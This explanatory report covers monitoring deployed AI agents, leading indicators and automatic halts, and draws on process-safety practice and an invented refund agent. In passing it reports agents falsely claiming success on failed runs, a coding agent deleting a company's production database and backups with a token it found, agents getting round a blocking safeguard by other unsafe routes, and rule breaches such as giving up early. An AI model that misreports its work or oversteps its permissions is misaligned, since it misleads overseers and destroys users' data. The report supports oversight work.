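# Leading indicators and automatic halts for deployed AI agents

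## What it means to monitor an agent and stop it early

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a database or a payment system. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code and change records, often with nobody watching the individual actions. Monitoring an agent means measuring its work while it serves real users, and halting it means stopping that work when the measurements get worse. Timing is the main difficulty, because people often discover the harm from bad work days or weeks later.

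The refund agent is an invented example. It handles 2,000 refund requests a day for a retailer and normally gets 4% of them wrong. Each faulty refund loses the company $60, so an ordinary day brings 80 faults and a loss of $4,800. Staff grade a random sample of 200 of the day's refunds, and the accounts show the true losses after 14 days. If the fault rate doubles to 8%, the agent makes 80 extra faulty refunds a day. By the time the first loss figures arrive, it has made 1,120 extra faulty refunds, at a cost of $67,200.

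Every software health check can pass throughout those two weeks. The servers are up, replies come quickly, and the payment system accepts each refund, since a refund to a customer who was owed nothing is still a valid payment. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, separates operational monitoring, which checks whether the system keeps up a consistent service, from functionality monitoring, which checks whether it still works as intended. Health checks are only operational monitoring. A real customer-support agent in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) stayed within its 90-second response limit for about five weeks with no recorded operational incident. In a separate assessment, experts had found at least one error in 9.3% of the agent's interactions. That was far better than the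 comparison system's 25.9%, but monitoring response times would not have revealed either error rate.

### The terms, applied to the refund agent

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the request to the final output, so the refund agent makes 2,000 runs a day. Anthropic, an AI developer, calls a run a "trial", while most research papers use the term "trajectory". A step is one action within a run, together with the result it returns. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives a sample refund task in which the agent must verify the customer's identity, process a refund of at most $100 and send a confirmation, which makes at least three steps. The trace is the stored record of a run's steps, tool calls, results, times and costs. The fleet is all the runs and agents that an operator has in service at one time.

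The end metric is the measure of harm or success that the operator cares about, and it is usually known late. For the refund agent, it is the money lost to faulty refunds. A leading indicator is an early signal whose changes predict later changes in the end metric. The number of faults in the daily sample is a good candidate because it averages 8 in normal service and 16 after the decline. An indicator's baseline is the set of values it takes while the agent works acceptably. Here, those values are counts scattered around 8. Setting a baseline is harder than it sounds, and Rao and colleagues list baselines and deviation thresholds among the gaps that practitioners named at NIST's workshops in 2025.

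The sample count is only a candidate indicator until someone has checked that it predicts losses. Some plausible signals fail this check. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested whether coherence and stability scores would have predicted falling accuracy in long conversations. As the models failed, their replies grew more alike and stayed locally coherent, so an alarm triggered by a drop in the scores would not have gone off.

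A halt rule is written in advance and states which reading triggers a stop, what is stopped, and who or what stops it. Suppose the retailer decides that if graders find 15 or more faults among the 200, the payment system will refuse further refunds from the agent until a manager has reviewed the case. This rule would raise a false alarm (an alarm when nothing has gone wrong) about once every two months, because a sample drawn at a true fault rate of 4% will sometimes contain 15 or more faults by chance.

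Detection delay is the time from the start of a decline to the alarm. If the decline begins on Monday morning and the count reaches 15 on Wednesday evening, the delay is three days and 240 extra faulty refunds have gone out. Lead time is the time from the alarm to the harm it predicts. The lead time is eleven days if measured to the day the accounts would have shown the decline, and a halt on Wednesday prevents 880 extra faulty refunds, which saves the company $52,800.

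The graders behind that last figure look at refunds the agent has already made, so their count comes before the accounts but after the faults themselves. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) makes the same distinction for monitors that read a model while it writes. Failure detection raises an alarm once the failure is under way, while early warning raises one before it begins, and the usual scoring methods count detection as early warning. An operator who claims lead time therefore has to say which harm the alarm precedes.

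### Why ordinary software monitoring falls short

Most software failures are easy to notice because the program crashes, times out or returns an error code. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) calls these failures loud. It calls a failure silent when the system returns HTTP 200 (the web's standard success code) and passes every health check, but the content is wrong. Pandey and Singh found a silent failure while stress-testing a gateway that passes requests to language models. Two processes serving the same conversation overwrote each other's copy of its history, so the model lost access to earlier turns, yet every request still reported success.

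Agents are exposed to this because they build each step on what their tools return. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, sent plausible mistakes, such as a slightly misnamed search filter, to 15 public research databases. Eleven answered at least one such mistake with a success code and a wrong result. In the worst case, the database ignored the filter and returned a count 691 times too large. The agent's own account of its work is also unreliable. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined simulated service tasks and found that in settings where only the agent could act, it claimed success in 45–48% of failed runs although the records showed otherwise. The share was 3% in settings where the customer could act too.

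Few operators publish their incidents, so it is harder to learn how long such failures last in live service. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) documented 22 of them over eight weeks in a personal-assistant system with about 40 scheduled jobs. They stayed silent for between 13 hours and 60 days. The system's 4,286 unit tests and 827 governance checks kept passing during most of the incidents, and a person reading the output caught roughly 70% of the failures. Wu counted only incidents that had a silent phase, which partly explains the tests' poor results. The durations are more informative, as is Wu's estimate that finding a silent failure took ten to a hundred times as long as repairing it.

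Errors also carry over from step to step. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, used step-by-step labels of agent runs to compare what follows correct and wrong steps. In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Some of that jump must come from hard tasks, on which mistakes cluster anyway, but a wrong step still predicts another. In about 84% of the failed runs, the last step seemed correct on its own. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs and found that the fault typically entered less than a fifth of the way through. A monitor that checks only final results therefore typically detects the failure after most of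 the run has built on the fault.

Finally, the same input can give different outputs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) assesses consistency by whether repeated attempts at a task reach the same result, take similar paths and cost similar amounts. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds at a task 75% of the time will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. So if the refund agent mishandles a request on Tuesday that it handled well on Monday, that alone is weak evidence of a decline, which has to be judged from success rates over many attempts.

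### One run or the whole fleet

Run-level monitoring checks the steps of a single run as they happen for signs that the run is going wrong. Fleet-level monitoring tracks a rate across many runs to detect whether the agent's work has got worse overall. A run-level monitor can prevent a particular refund from going wrong if it acts before the payment step. Fleet-level monitoring cannot do this, but it can detect a rise from 4% to 8% that no single trace would reveal.

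When faulty runs are rare, a run-level monitor's false alarms can outnumber its correct ones. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of the refund agent's faulty runs and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones. On a normal day it flags 64 faulty runs and 192 good ones, so three out of four flags are wrong. A rule that stopped every flagged run would hold up 192 customers to prevent 64 faults. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, conclude from this kind of low precision that such a monitor should rank runs for human review, not replace that review.

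The same flags can still help detect a decline across the whole fleet. After the decline, the monitor flags 128 faulty runs and 184 good ones a day, 312 in total, up from 256. The daily total varies by chance by only about 15 either way, so a rise of 56 is noticeable even though most of the flagged runs are still good.

Fleet-level rates can also mislead, because the measuring process can change along with the agent. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) studied 2,611 graded interviews conducted by a live job-interview agent. Two reviewers scoring the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, more than the agent improved over five months (0.53). The raw trend flattened when the stricter reviewer joined. Half of a batch's grades arrived about a week or more after the interviews. The agent's reliability also changed between logged releases, when the firm had recorded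 no changes to it. The paper's rough estimate is that an evaluation of this agent loses most of its value as a guide to current performance after about five weeks.

### Four responses to an alarm

The mildest response is to alert a person and let the agent carry on. Faults continue until someone acts. At the doubled rate, if nobody reads the alert for twelve hours, the agent issues about 40 extra faulty refunds. Warning the agent instead does little. In tests by Dip and colleagues on seven open models, agents facing silently wrong data gave wrong answers 74.0% of the time with no safeguard and 70.1% of the time after a warning that the result had failed a check. When the surrounding software withheld the bad value, the figure fell to 1.7%, but the agents mostly reported that they could not determine the answer.

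An operator can also pause the agent and keep its state, meaning the conversation so far, the records it has read and the step it was about to take. A person can then inspect the run and let it continue. Wang and colleagues describe how resuming can cause a duplicate payment. Payment software commonly uses a key attached to the original request to detect a repeat and block the second payment. An agent restored to an earlier point rewrites its request, perhaps in different words, so the key may not match and the customer may get a second refund.

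Stopping an agent permanently leaves its task unfinished, so someone else has to do it. For this case, the Amazon Web Services guidance *Operational recovery and consumption monitoring* calls for rehearsed procedures that staff can carry out without the agent's infrastructure. Blocking one forbidden action is weaker than stopping the run. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) reports an experiment in which a safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, however, agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

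The remaining response is to roll back to an earlier version of the agent. *AgentEval* (2026) describes a pilot in which a team replaced a customer-service agent's structured instructions with free-form ones. Step-level grading showed that the agent's account lookups had become worse, and the team reverted the change within hours. Rolling back works when the operator's own change caused the decline. A second agent in the pilot got worse after the provider updated the underlying model, and the team had to make a targeted fix instead.

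"Rollback" can also mean returning a single run to a saved point. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) raised task success from 52% to 73% by returning flagged runs to a checkpoint and rerunning them with a repair prompt. But Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's state would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. They attributed another 56 to faults in the plan, the brief or the stopping rule, which a restored run would have repeated. Neither kind of rollback recovers a refund the agent has already paid.

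Operators can combine these responses. The retailer might pause payouts, alert the manager and restore last week's instructions within an hour. How drastic the first response should be depends on how much harm the agent could do and whether anyone could undo that harm.

### From the harm to the test

Setting up an early stop involves eight decisions, each resting on the ones before it:

1. The harm: which loss the operator wants to prevent. For the retailer, money paid out in faulty refunds.
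2. The indicator: what changes before that loss shows up, such as the share of refunds that are faulty.
3. The signal: the data that yield the indicator, here 200 graded refunds a day.
4. The threshold: the reading that counts as an alarm, such as 15 faults in the sample.
5. The stop: how much halts, from one refund to every agent in the fleet, and by what mechanism. One option is a circuit breaker, software that cuts off an operation automatically after repeated failures.
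6. The decision: who may confirm the halt, extend it or overrule it.
7. The restart: what evidence the manager needs before payouts resume.
8. The test: a deliberate fault, introduced to see whether the alarm sounds and the stop works.

Operators are tempted to skip testing safeguards because a broken safeguard looks the same as a working one that has found no problems. Wu broke something on purpose, and a new check didn't detect it. This led Wu to discover that 67 of the system's checks had been running an empty line of code for months and passing every time.

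## Deciding which harms to prevent and how fast a stop must come

The first task is to list what the agent could do wrong. The refund agent can give a refund to a customer who isn't owed one, refuse a refund that is owed, promise one that the terms of sale rule out, or send one customer's details to another. Staff can correct some of these errors, for example by paying a wrongly refused customer the next day and apologizing, but they can't undo the disclosure of an address that another customer has already read.

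*Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, published by the nonprofit Partnership on AI in September 2025, offers a way to rank such harms by stakes, reversibility and affordances. Stakes are how serious the consequences of a failure could be. They are high when an agent can reach sensitive personal or financial data or alter critical code, and low when it schedules meetings or summarizes text. Reversibility is how easily someone can undo an action. Payments, deletions and sent messages count as irreversible, while work in a test environment is reversible. Affordances are what the agent's design allows it to do. An agent that picks and combines its own tools and keeps its memory between sessions has many, and one that follows a fixed workflow has few. The more affordances an agent has, the more likely its failures are to be subtle or to set off further failures.

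The refund agent handles financial data and makes payments, so its stakes are high and its main action is irreversible, but its tools are fixed. A coding agent with access to a company's live systems can rank high on all three factors.

The same work argues for real-time failure detection, in which automated monitoring follows an agent's behavior as it happens, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or calls in a person. Its reasoning is that an agent acts directly on the world, so its actions themselves cause the incident, whatever design flaw lies behind them. Because no single control catches everything, it recommends checks before and during an action, and across steps. It also acknowledges that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a badly calibrated monitor can overwhelm its users or miss critical failures. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's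 What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) observes that regulators and developers now expect real-time monitoring, but that no mature infrastructure for it exists at the scale of current deployments. An operator therefore needs to know which harms require a response within seconds and which can wait for the next day's figures.

### The time allowance

Process safety, the branch of engineering that prevents fires, explosions and chemical releases, has a standard way to work this out. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, which takes its definition from the international standard IEC 61508, describes the period between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. An automatic shutdown has to finish within that period. It consists of a sensor, a logic unit that decides, and a final element, such as a valve, that carries out the stop. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying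 SIF Response Time*, adds up the response times of the three and requires the total to stay below the process safety time, less a small correction for error in the trip setting. The equivalent for an agent is:

detection delay + decision time + time to stop < time to unacceptable harm

To find the right-hand side, the retailer must decide how much extra loss it would accept from one decline. Suppose it would accept $15,000. At the doubled fault rate, the 80 extra faulty refunds a day cost $4,800, or $200 an hour, so the extra loss would reach $15,000 in 75 hours, just over three days.

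The three terms on the left have to fit into those 75 hours. In the earlier example, the alarm came after three days, when the decline had already cost $14,400. The loss would reach the $15,000 limit three hours later. If the manager read the alert twelve hours after it came, the loss would be $16,800, or $1,800 over the limit. To allow for a manager who is asleep, the retailer needs the alarm to come within about two days. Two days to detect the decline, twelve hours to decide and one hour to clear payments already in the queue add up to 61 hours and a loss of $12,200.

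That plan has 14 hours to spare, and engineers disagree about how large the margin should be. A common rule of thumb is that the shutdown should take less than half the process safety time. Dearden finds this rule somewhat arbitrary because it ignores how long the equipment must last and how it ages. The alternative is to estimate how much each part will slow down, which might be 0.5% a year for electronics but 7–10% for a valve that collects deposits. In an agent deployment, grading is the part most likely to slow down, as the late grades in Zhang and Esposito's study suggest. The retailer's plan would fail if its graders fell a day behind.

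Dearden counts the time allowed for a stop from when the reading crosses the trip point, because people may not know when the underlying failure began. But the retailer loses money from the first hour of the decline, so its allowance has to include the time before the alarm.

The allowance also depends on how bad the decline is. If the fault rate rose only to 6%, the $15,000 would last about six days. At 20%, it would last less than 19 hours, and the loss would pass the limit before graders had a full day's refunds to sample. Daily grading can therefore protect the retailer from a moderate decline, but detecting a severe one in time requires a faster signal, such as the total paid out each hour.

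Some harms happen too fast for any signal to come first. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, did this in nine seconds with one call to the cloud provider Railway. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. Nobody can notice and stop a deletion in nine seconds, so only a check before the command ran would have prevented it.

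A stop that takes one minute may come too late to prevent most of the damage. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an alleged case involving Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. If the files were deleted at a steady rate, a developer who intervened after one minute would have lost about 28,000 of them.

An operator can also change the allowance by making the action reversible. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, explains that the agent found a long-lived access token on disk and sent the deletion straight to an older API, which carried it out at once. Customers who deleted data through Railway's dashboard already had 48 hours to undo the deletion. Railway recovered the PocketOS data and extended the 48-hour window to the API, so someone who notices a deletion the next day can now reverse it. The customer's software may still be down until someone restores the database.

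### How refineries came to separate leading from lagging indicators

An allowance is useful only if the operator watches something that changes within it. The explosion at BP's Texas City oil refinery on March 23, 2005, shows why. Operators restarting a distillation tower pumped flammable liquid into it for over three hours without letting any out. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) found that the level gauge showed the liquid falling as the tower overfilled. A separate high-level alarm never went off. At 1:04 p.m., the gauge indicated 7.9 feet when the true level was 158 feet. Sixteen minutes later, vapor from the overflow exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

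The refinery's managers had believed that safety was improving. In July 2004 they reported a "best ever" injury rate to a visiting BP executive, and six days before the explosion the site's leader told supervisors that safety performance in 2005 might be the best ever. But accidental releases of material, which BP recorded but did not use to manage the refinery, had risen from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004.

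The injury rate was a lagging indicator and, worse, it measured a different harm. Most workplace injuries come from slips, falls and vehicle accidents, whereas explosions come from corrosion, faulty instruments and overfilled vessels. A refinery can reduce the first kind of accident while the second becomes more likely. BP commissioned a panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its five US refineries. Baker, Bowman and colleagues (2007), in *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel*, concluded that BP had mistaken better injury rates for evidence that its process risks were under control, and that this had created a false sense of confidence. They added that BP was not the only company to do this. An agent operator makes the same mistake by treating uptime and response times as evidence that refunds are correct.

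Better signals were available at Texas City. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid rose above the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of the tower's startups, and in nearly half it stayed there for over an hour. The control system had stored these readings, but operators did not report them and managers did not look them up. The share of safety tasks that staff completed on time also fell, from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004. The refinery's process safety manager linked the fall to a 2003 decision to drop the measure from the bonus formula. Baker and colleagues found that BP combined its refineries' figures as they moved up the company, so senior managers could no longer see how any one refinery was doing. An average across a fleet of agents can hide one failing agent in the same way.

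Britain had begun work on the problem before Texas City, after incidents in 2000 at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland. This work led to *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide (HSG254) that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) wrote with the chemical industry. A company using the guide first identifies what can go wrong and the control that should prevent it. The company then chooses a lagging indicator, which shows whether the control achieved its purpose, and leading indicators, which show whether staff and equipment are carrying out the control's critical parts. HSE calls this pairing "dual assurance".

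For the refund agent, one control is the rule that it must look up the order before paying. The leading indicator could be the share of runs in which the agent made the lookup, and the lagging indicator could be the number of graded refunds with no valid order. The two indicators are most informative when they diverge. If lookups drop to 90% of runs but refunds without a valid order stay rare, HSE's guidance would suggest that the leading indicator is too far removed from whatever prevents the harm. If the agent makes every lookup and refunds without a valid order still double, the control is ineffective, perhaps because the order database returns the wrong records.

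HSE uses "leading" more narrowly than people who monitor agents usually do. Its leading indicators show whether a necessary activity takes place. A count of faulty refunds would be a lagging indicator, because each fault is a failed outcome, even though the count can help predict later losses. HSE also wants the management team, not the person responsible for the activity, to decide how far a leading indicator may slip before it needs their attention. Similarly, the team that runs the agent should not set the retailer's $15,000 limit, because it has an obvious interest in a generous figure.

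After Texas City, the CSB called for a common industry standard. The American Petroleum Institute (API) published the first edition in 2010, and API's *Recommended Practice 754* (2021) is the third. It sorts events into four tiers. Keim, presenting the standard for API, explained that Tiers 1 and 2 have standard definitions so that the public can compare companies, while each company defines its own Tiers 3 and 4. The tiers could map onto the refund agent like this:

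| Tier | In a refinery | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A release of material with greater consequences | Extra losses from one decline pass $15,000, or a stranger receives a customer's details |
| 2 | A release with lesser consequences | The agent pays a faulty refund |
| 3 | A challenge to a safety system | The payment system blocks a refund above the agent's limit |
| 4 | A lapse in operating discipline or management | Graders finish late, or staff change the agent's instructions without testing them |

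The lower tiers are useful because their events are more frequent and do less damage. A blocked refund costs the retailer nothing but shows that the agent tried to make a payment it should not have. According to AIChE's *Predict Incidents with Process Safety Performance Indicators*, a serious event may be close when minor ones become more frequent. The UK-based Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) is more cautious and warns that even leading metrics do not predict the future. These metrics give managers a chance to act on a developing problem.

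### What does not carry over from refineries

A refinery's hazards are physical, so engineers can model them. For example, they can use a tower's size and the rate at which liquid enters to calculate when it will overflow. After the Texas City accident, the CSB reconstructed how the pressure at the bottom of the overflow pipe climbed from about 21 to 64 pounds per square inch and forced the relief valves open. Yet an earlier hazard review had dismissed overfilling the tower as not credible.

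No comparable calculation predicts how fast an agent's fault rate will rise or which new kind of fault will appear. Pipes usually corrode over months or years, but an update to the underlying model can alter all 2,000 of the day's runs at once. Small failures are also a weaker guide to large ones. Leaks of different sizes often share a cause, such as corrosion, so counting the small ones gives some warning of the large ones. A rise in faulty refunds may give no warning that the agent will send a customer's address to a stranger. Faults are also harder to define than leaks. Whether material has escaped from a pipe is a physical fact, but two graders can disagree about whether a refund was faulty.

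An operator can still calculate the most damage that an agent's permissions allow. According to a note to EEMUA's definition, a safety system should respond fast enough under worst-case conditions. For the refund agent, the worst case is that every refund is wrong. It would then make 1,920 extra faulty refunds a day at $60 each, a daily loss of $115,200, and the loss would pass $15,000 in about three hours. If the retailer held every approved refund for 24 hours before paying it, staff would have about 27 hours to cancel the bad ones before the loss passed $15,000, but honest customers would wait an extra day for their money.

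## Choosing leading indicators and checking that they lead

With twelve hours for the manager's decision and one for the payment queue, an indicator helps the retailer only if it raises the alarm at least 13 hours before the extra loss reaches $15,000. The count of faults in the daily sample is one candidate. Most operators already store the data for several others, which fall into four families:

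| Family | Measure | Failure it may foreshadow |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Failed tool calls as a share of all tool calls; retries per run | The agent guesses at data it could not fetch |
| Process | Share of runs that repeat the same action | The agent is stuck and gives up or improvises |
| Process | Steps and cost per run | The agent struggles, or its requests have become harder |
| Output | Share of sampled results that graders mark as faulty | Losses that reach the accounts later |
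| Output | Rule breaches per 1,000 runs, such as paying without an order lookup | Refunds with no valid order |
| Human | Share of the agent's decisions that staff override or edit | Similar faults in cases that staff do not see |
| Human | Reopened cases and escalations per 1,000 runs | Wrongly refused refunds and lost customers |
| Inputs | Mix of request types, compared with the previous month | Faults on work that nobody has tested |
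| Inputs | Range of values that each tool returns | Decisions that rest on wrong data |
| Inputs | Versions of the model, the instructions and each tool | A sudden change in every run |

### What each family can reveal

Tool errors are the easiest leading indicator to count. *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (2026) measures the share of a run's tool results that have an error status. It also detects loops by reducing each action to a short signature and looking for signatures that repeat or alternate. Neither measure covers replies that are valid but incomplete, which *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) counts separately as the partial response rate. For example, if an order database starts omitting delivery dates, the partial response rate rises while the error rate stays at zero, and refunds that depend on those dates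 are likely to go wrong next.

Agents also produce steps that the surrounding software cannot parse as valid actions. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, found such steps in 21% of runs, and more often in longer tasks. The tasks were synthetic and most of the models were old, so an operator should measure the rate for its own agents.

Every trace contains run length, but this measure can mislead on its own because hard tasks cause both long runs and failures. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) reported that coding agents' failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer on average than their successful ones. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, found the same pattern in 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the same 500 tasks. Each agent's failed runs were 14% to 112% longer than its successful ones. But when they compared different agents on the same task, the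 successful agents took more steps, 44.0 on average against 39.6. A rise in steps per refund may therefore mean only that customers are sending harder requests, and Mehtiyev and Assunção advise against using run length as a standalone signal.

They found a clearer pattern in what agents did first. Agents that spent more of their first ten steps editing code solved fewer tasks (a correlation of −0.78), and agents that read more before their first edit solved more. These results compare different agents, so they do not show that a change in one agent's habits precedes a decline in its work.

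According to TechRadar's *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'*, Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chipmaker AMD, analyzed more than 6,800 Claude Code sessions and saw the agent shift from researching first to editing first. Breaches of a rule against behavior such as giving up early rose from zero in early March 2026 to about ten a day. Laurenzo did the analysis afterward, so it shows that these signals changed during a period of complaints, but not that they changed before the work got worse. An operator can watch for similar shifts with a measure from *Agent Drift* (2026), which uses a chi-squared test to estimate whether the number of calls to each tool differs between successive periods by more than chance would explain.

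Anthropic later confirmed that Claude Code had got worse. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes the company made in March and April, and it shows the value of human signals, because users noticed the problems first. Anthropic began investigating in early March but had trouble telling the reports from normal variation in feedback, and at first neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. One of the changes contained a bug that kept discarding the agent's earlier reasoning, which made it forgetful and repetitive. Some users separately reported that their usage limits were draining faster than expected, and Anthropic believes the same bug was responsible, so a process signal, cost per session, was probably rising too.

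Human signals work only if the person who sees the fault has a reason to report it. A customer whose refund the agent wrongly refuses will probably complain, but a customer who receives $60 by mistake probably won't. The retailer may therefore learn about wrongful refusals from reopened cases but not about mistaken refunds, the loss it most wants to prevent.

Measurements of an agent's inputs can change before the agent makes a mistake. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026) describes a data source that silently switched from percentages to decimals, so that 75 became 0.75. A monitoring agent that reviewed the tool logs in batches noticed the shift. No single run would have revealed it, because 0.75 is a plausible number.

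### Replaying declines and quiet periods

To find out whether a candidate indicator leads, the operator replays stored records in time order with the alarm threshold already fixed. For each past decline, the operator notes whether the alarm sounded and how long before the harm, then counts the false alarms in periods when the agent was working acceptably. The replay may use only data that existed at the time, so if graders finished Monday's sample on Tuesday, the replay can't use that count until Tuesday.

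Operators testing a leading indicator can easily neglect the quiet periods, when no decline followed. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, studied statistics that ecologists use to predict events such as the collapse of a coral reef. In simulations where such events happened purely by chance, the common warning statistics gave more false positives than they should have. An operator who examines only the days before a decline can be misled in the same way, because among enough signals, one will have been rising by chance.

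Operators could test an agent's alarm the way hospitals have tested alarms for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They would measure how much sooner the alarm sounds than staff would have noticed the problem on their own. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that, among the cases one sepsis alarm correctly flagged, its median lead over clinicians' own recognition ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the hospital.

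An indicator's score also depends on whether it is calculated per patient or per prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the same sepsis model both ways on 31,951 hospital stays. The model's AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.86 using each patient's highest prediction before sepsis began, but 0.62 using every prediction. The share of alerts that were correct fell from 14.5% to 4%. An operator should count every alarm, because staff have to answer them all.

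Suppose the retailer has records of 180 quiet days and six past declines, each of which doubled the fault rate to 8%. It counts a decline as caught in time if the alarm left the necessary 13 hours. It then introduces the same six faults in a test environment with a second model, after resetting each indicator's baseline. The invented results are:

| Candidate | Caught in time, of 6 | Median lead when caught | False alarms in 180 quiet days | Caught in time on second model, of 6 | Decision |
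|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 or more faults in the daily sample | 5 | 51 hours | 3 | 5 | Keep |
| Payments without an order lookup | 3 | 71 hours | 1 | 3 | Keep |
| Steps per run | 4 | 60 hours | 22 | 4 | Drop |
| Replies that contain an apology | 5 | 63 hours | 2 | 1 | Drop |
| Reopened cases | 0 | None | 4 | 0 | Drop |

The daily sample missed one decline because the count did not reach 15 until the third evening, which left only three hours. Missing lookups caught that decline, so the two indicators together caught all six declines. Steps per run gave a false alarm about every eight days, mostly during sales, when customers sent complicated requests. Apologies seemed to be an excellent indicator until the retailer tried a model that rarely apologizes.

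Resetting the baseline before the second trial makes the comparison fairer. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* found that monitors calibrated on one model family and moved to another had an AUROC of 0.527, hardly better than chance. The same kind of monitor reached 0.885 when recalibrated on the new model, so the signal still carried information and the poor result came from the old baseline.

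Six declines are too few to measure an indicator's detection rate precisely. If it catches five of them, its true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%. Similarly, an indicator with no false alarms in 180 independent quiet days could still have a daily false-alarm rate of up to 1.7%, or one every two months. Choosing the best of many candidates on the same six declines also makes the chosen one look better than it is, so an operator with enough records should keep some declines back for a final check. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) recommends plotting the share of events caught against the share of false alarms at every possible threshold. If there are too few data to separate the two, the plot will show this before anyone relies on the indicator.

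### A test that plausible signals failed

Ali Şenol's *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* describes two experiments. The candidate indicators included consistency (whether repeated attempts reach the same answer), coherence (whether consecutive reasoning steps avoid contradiction) and stability (whether repeated attempts use similar wording). An operator can compute all three without knowing the correct answer, but coherence and stability gave no warning of falling accuracy.

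The first experiment used 48 math problems, each revealed piece by piece over four to nine turns. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-4 Scout and Mistral-7B attempted every problem twice, once with their earlier replies in view and once without. Keeping the replies cut GPT-4o-mini's final success from 90% to 69% and Mistral-7B's from 35% to 6%. Llama-4 Scout's success fell from 96% to 85%, which could have been chance. None of the three quality scores had a detectable link with final failure, although Şenol could measure consistency on only 29 of the problems.

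The second experiment used conversations of 100 turns in which the model had to keep track of a budget, warehouse stock, a laboratory procedure or project dates. A program calculated the correct answer at each turn. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B each went through 30 conversations. All three answered about 60% of the first five questions correctly, but about 10% of those after turn 20. Even when the questions never became harder, accuracy after turn 20 was 10–14% with the full history, compared with 82–86% when the model received a correct summary of the current state instead.

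The quality scores changed much less than accuracy did. Over the 100 turns, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by 0.53, while its coherence fell by only 0.07 and its stability rose slightly, to 0.98. Consistency fell by 0.15, but mostly after the drop in accuracy. A model with the wrong stock figure can reason coherently from it and give the same wrong answer every time.

Şenol also ran five standard change detectors (CUSUM, Page–Hinkley, EWMA, DDM and ADWIN) on the scores. These detect when a series departs from its earlier level. To count as an early warning, an alarm had to come within 33 turns of a planned change in difficulty and before the alarm from a detector run on accuracy itself. The signal also had to produce few false alarms and work across models. No signal met all these criteria. With the full history, the decline began at the first turn, so the detectors had no baseline from before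 it.

The conversations with correct summaries did not have that problem, but a rule based on coherence still did poorly. For Llama-3 70B, it signaled a change in 11 of the 18 conversations that contained one and in 6 of the 12 that did not. The main monitor was also flawed because it could not raise an alarm before turn 40, and some of the changes happened earlier. In a later check without that restriction, both the coherence and accuracy alarms went off in 14 conversations, and the coherence alarm came first in only four of them.

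Part of the trouble was the amount of data. Şenol derived the smallest drop in accuracy that a simple threshold can detect 80% of the time with a 5% chance of a false alarm:

smallest detectable drop = (1.645 × σ₀ + 0.842 × σ₁) / √n

Here n is the number of graded answers, and σ₀ and σ₁ are √(p(1 − p)) for the accuracy p before and after the drop. If accuracy starts at 80%, the smallest drop detectable from 20 answers in one conversation is 24 percentage points. Pooling the same stretch of six conversations lowers this minimum to 10 points, and pooling 18 lowers it to 5. Checking at every turn creates more chances for a false alarm, which raises the minimum for one conversation to 38 points. In simulations of the actual detectors, accuracy had to drop by about 50 points to be detected in a single conversation, but the planned changes had lowered it by only 10 to 30.

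For the refund agent, with 200 grades a day and a normal accuracy of 96%, the smallest drop detectable in one day is 3.9 points. The rise in faults from 4% to 8% lowers accuracy by 4 points, which is just large enough to detect. A 5% daily chance of a false alarm means about one false alarm every 20 days.

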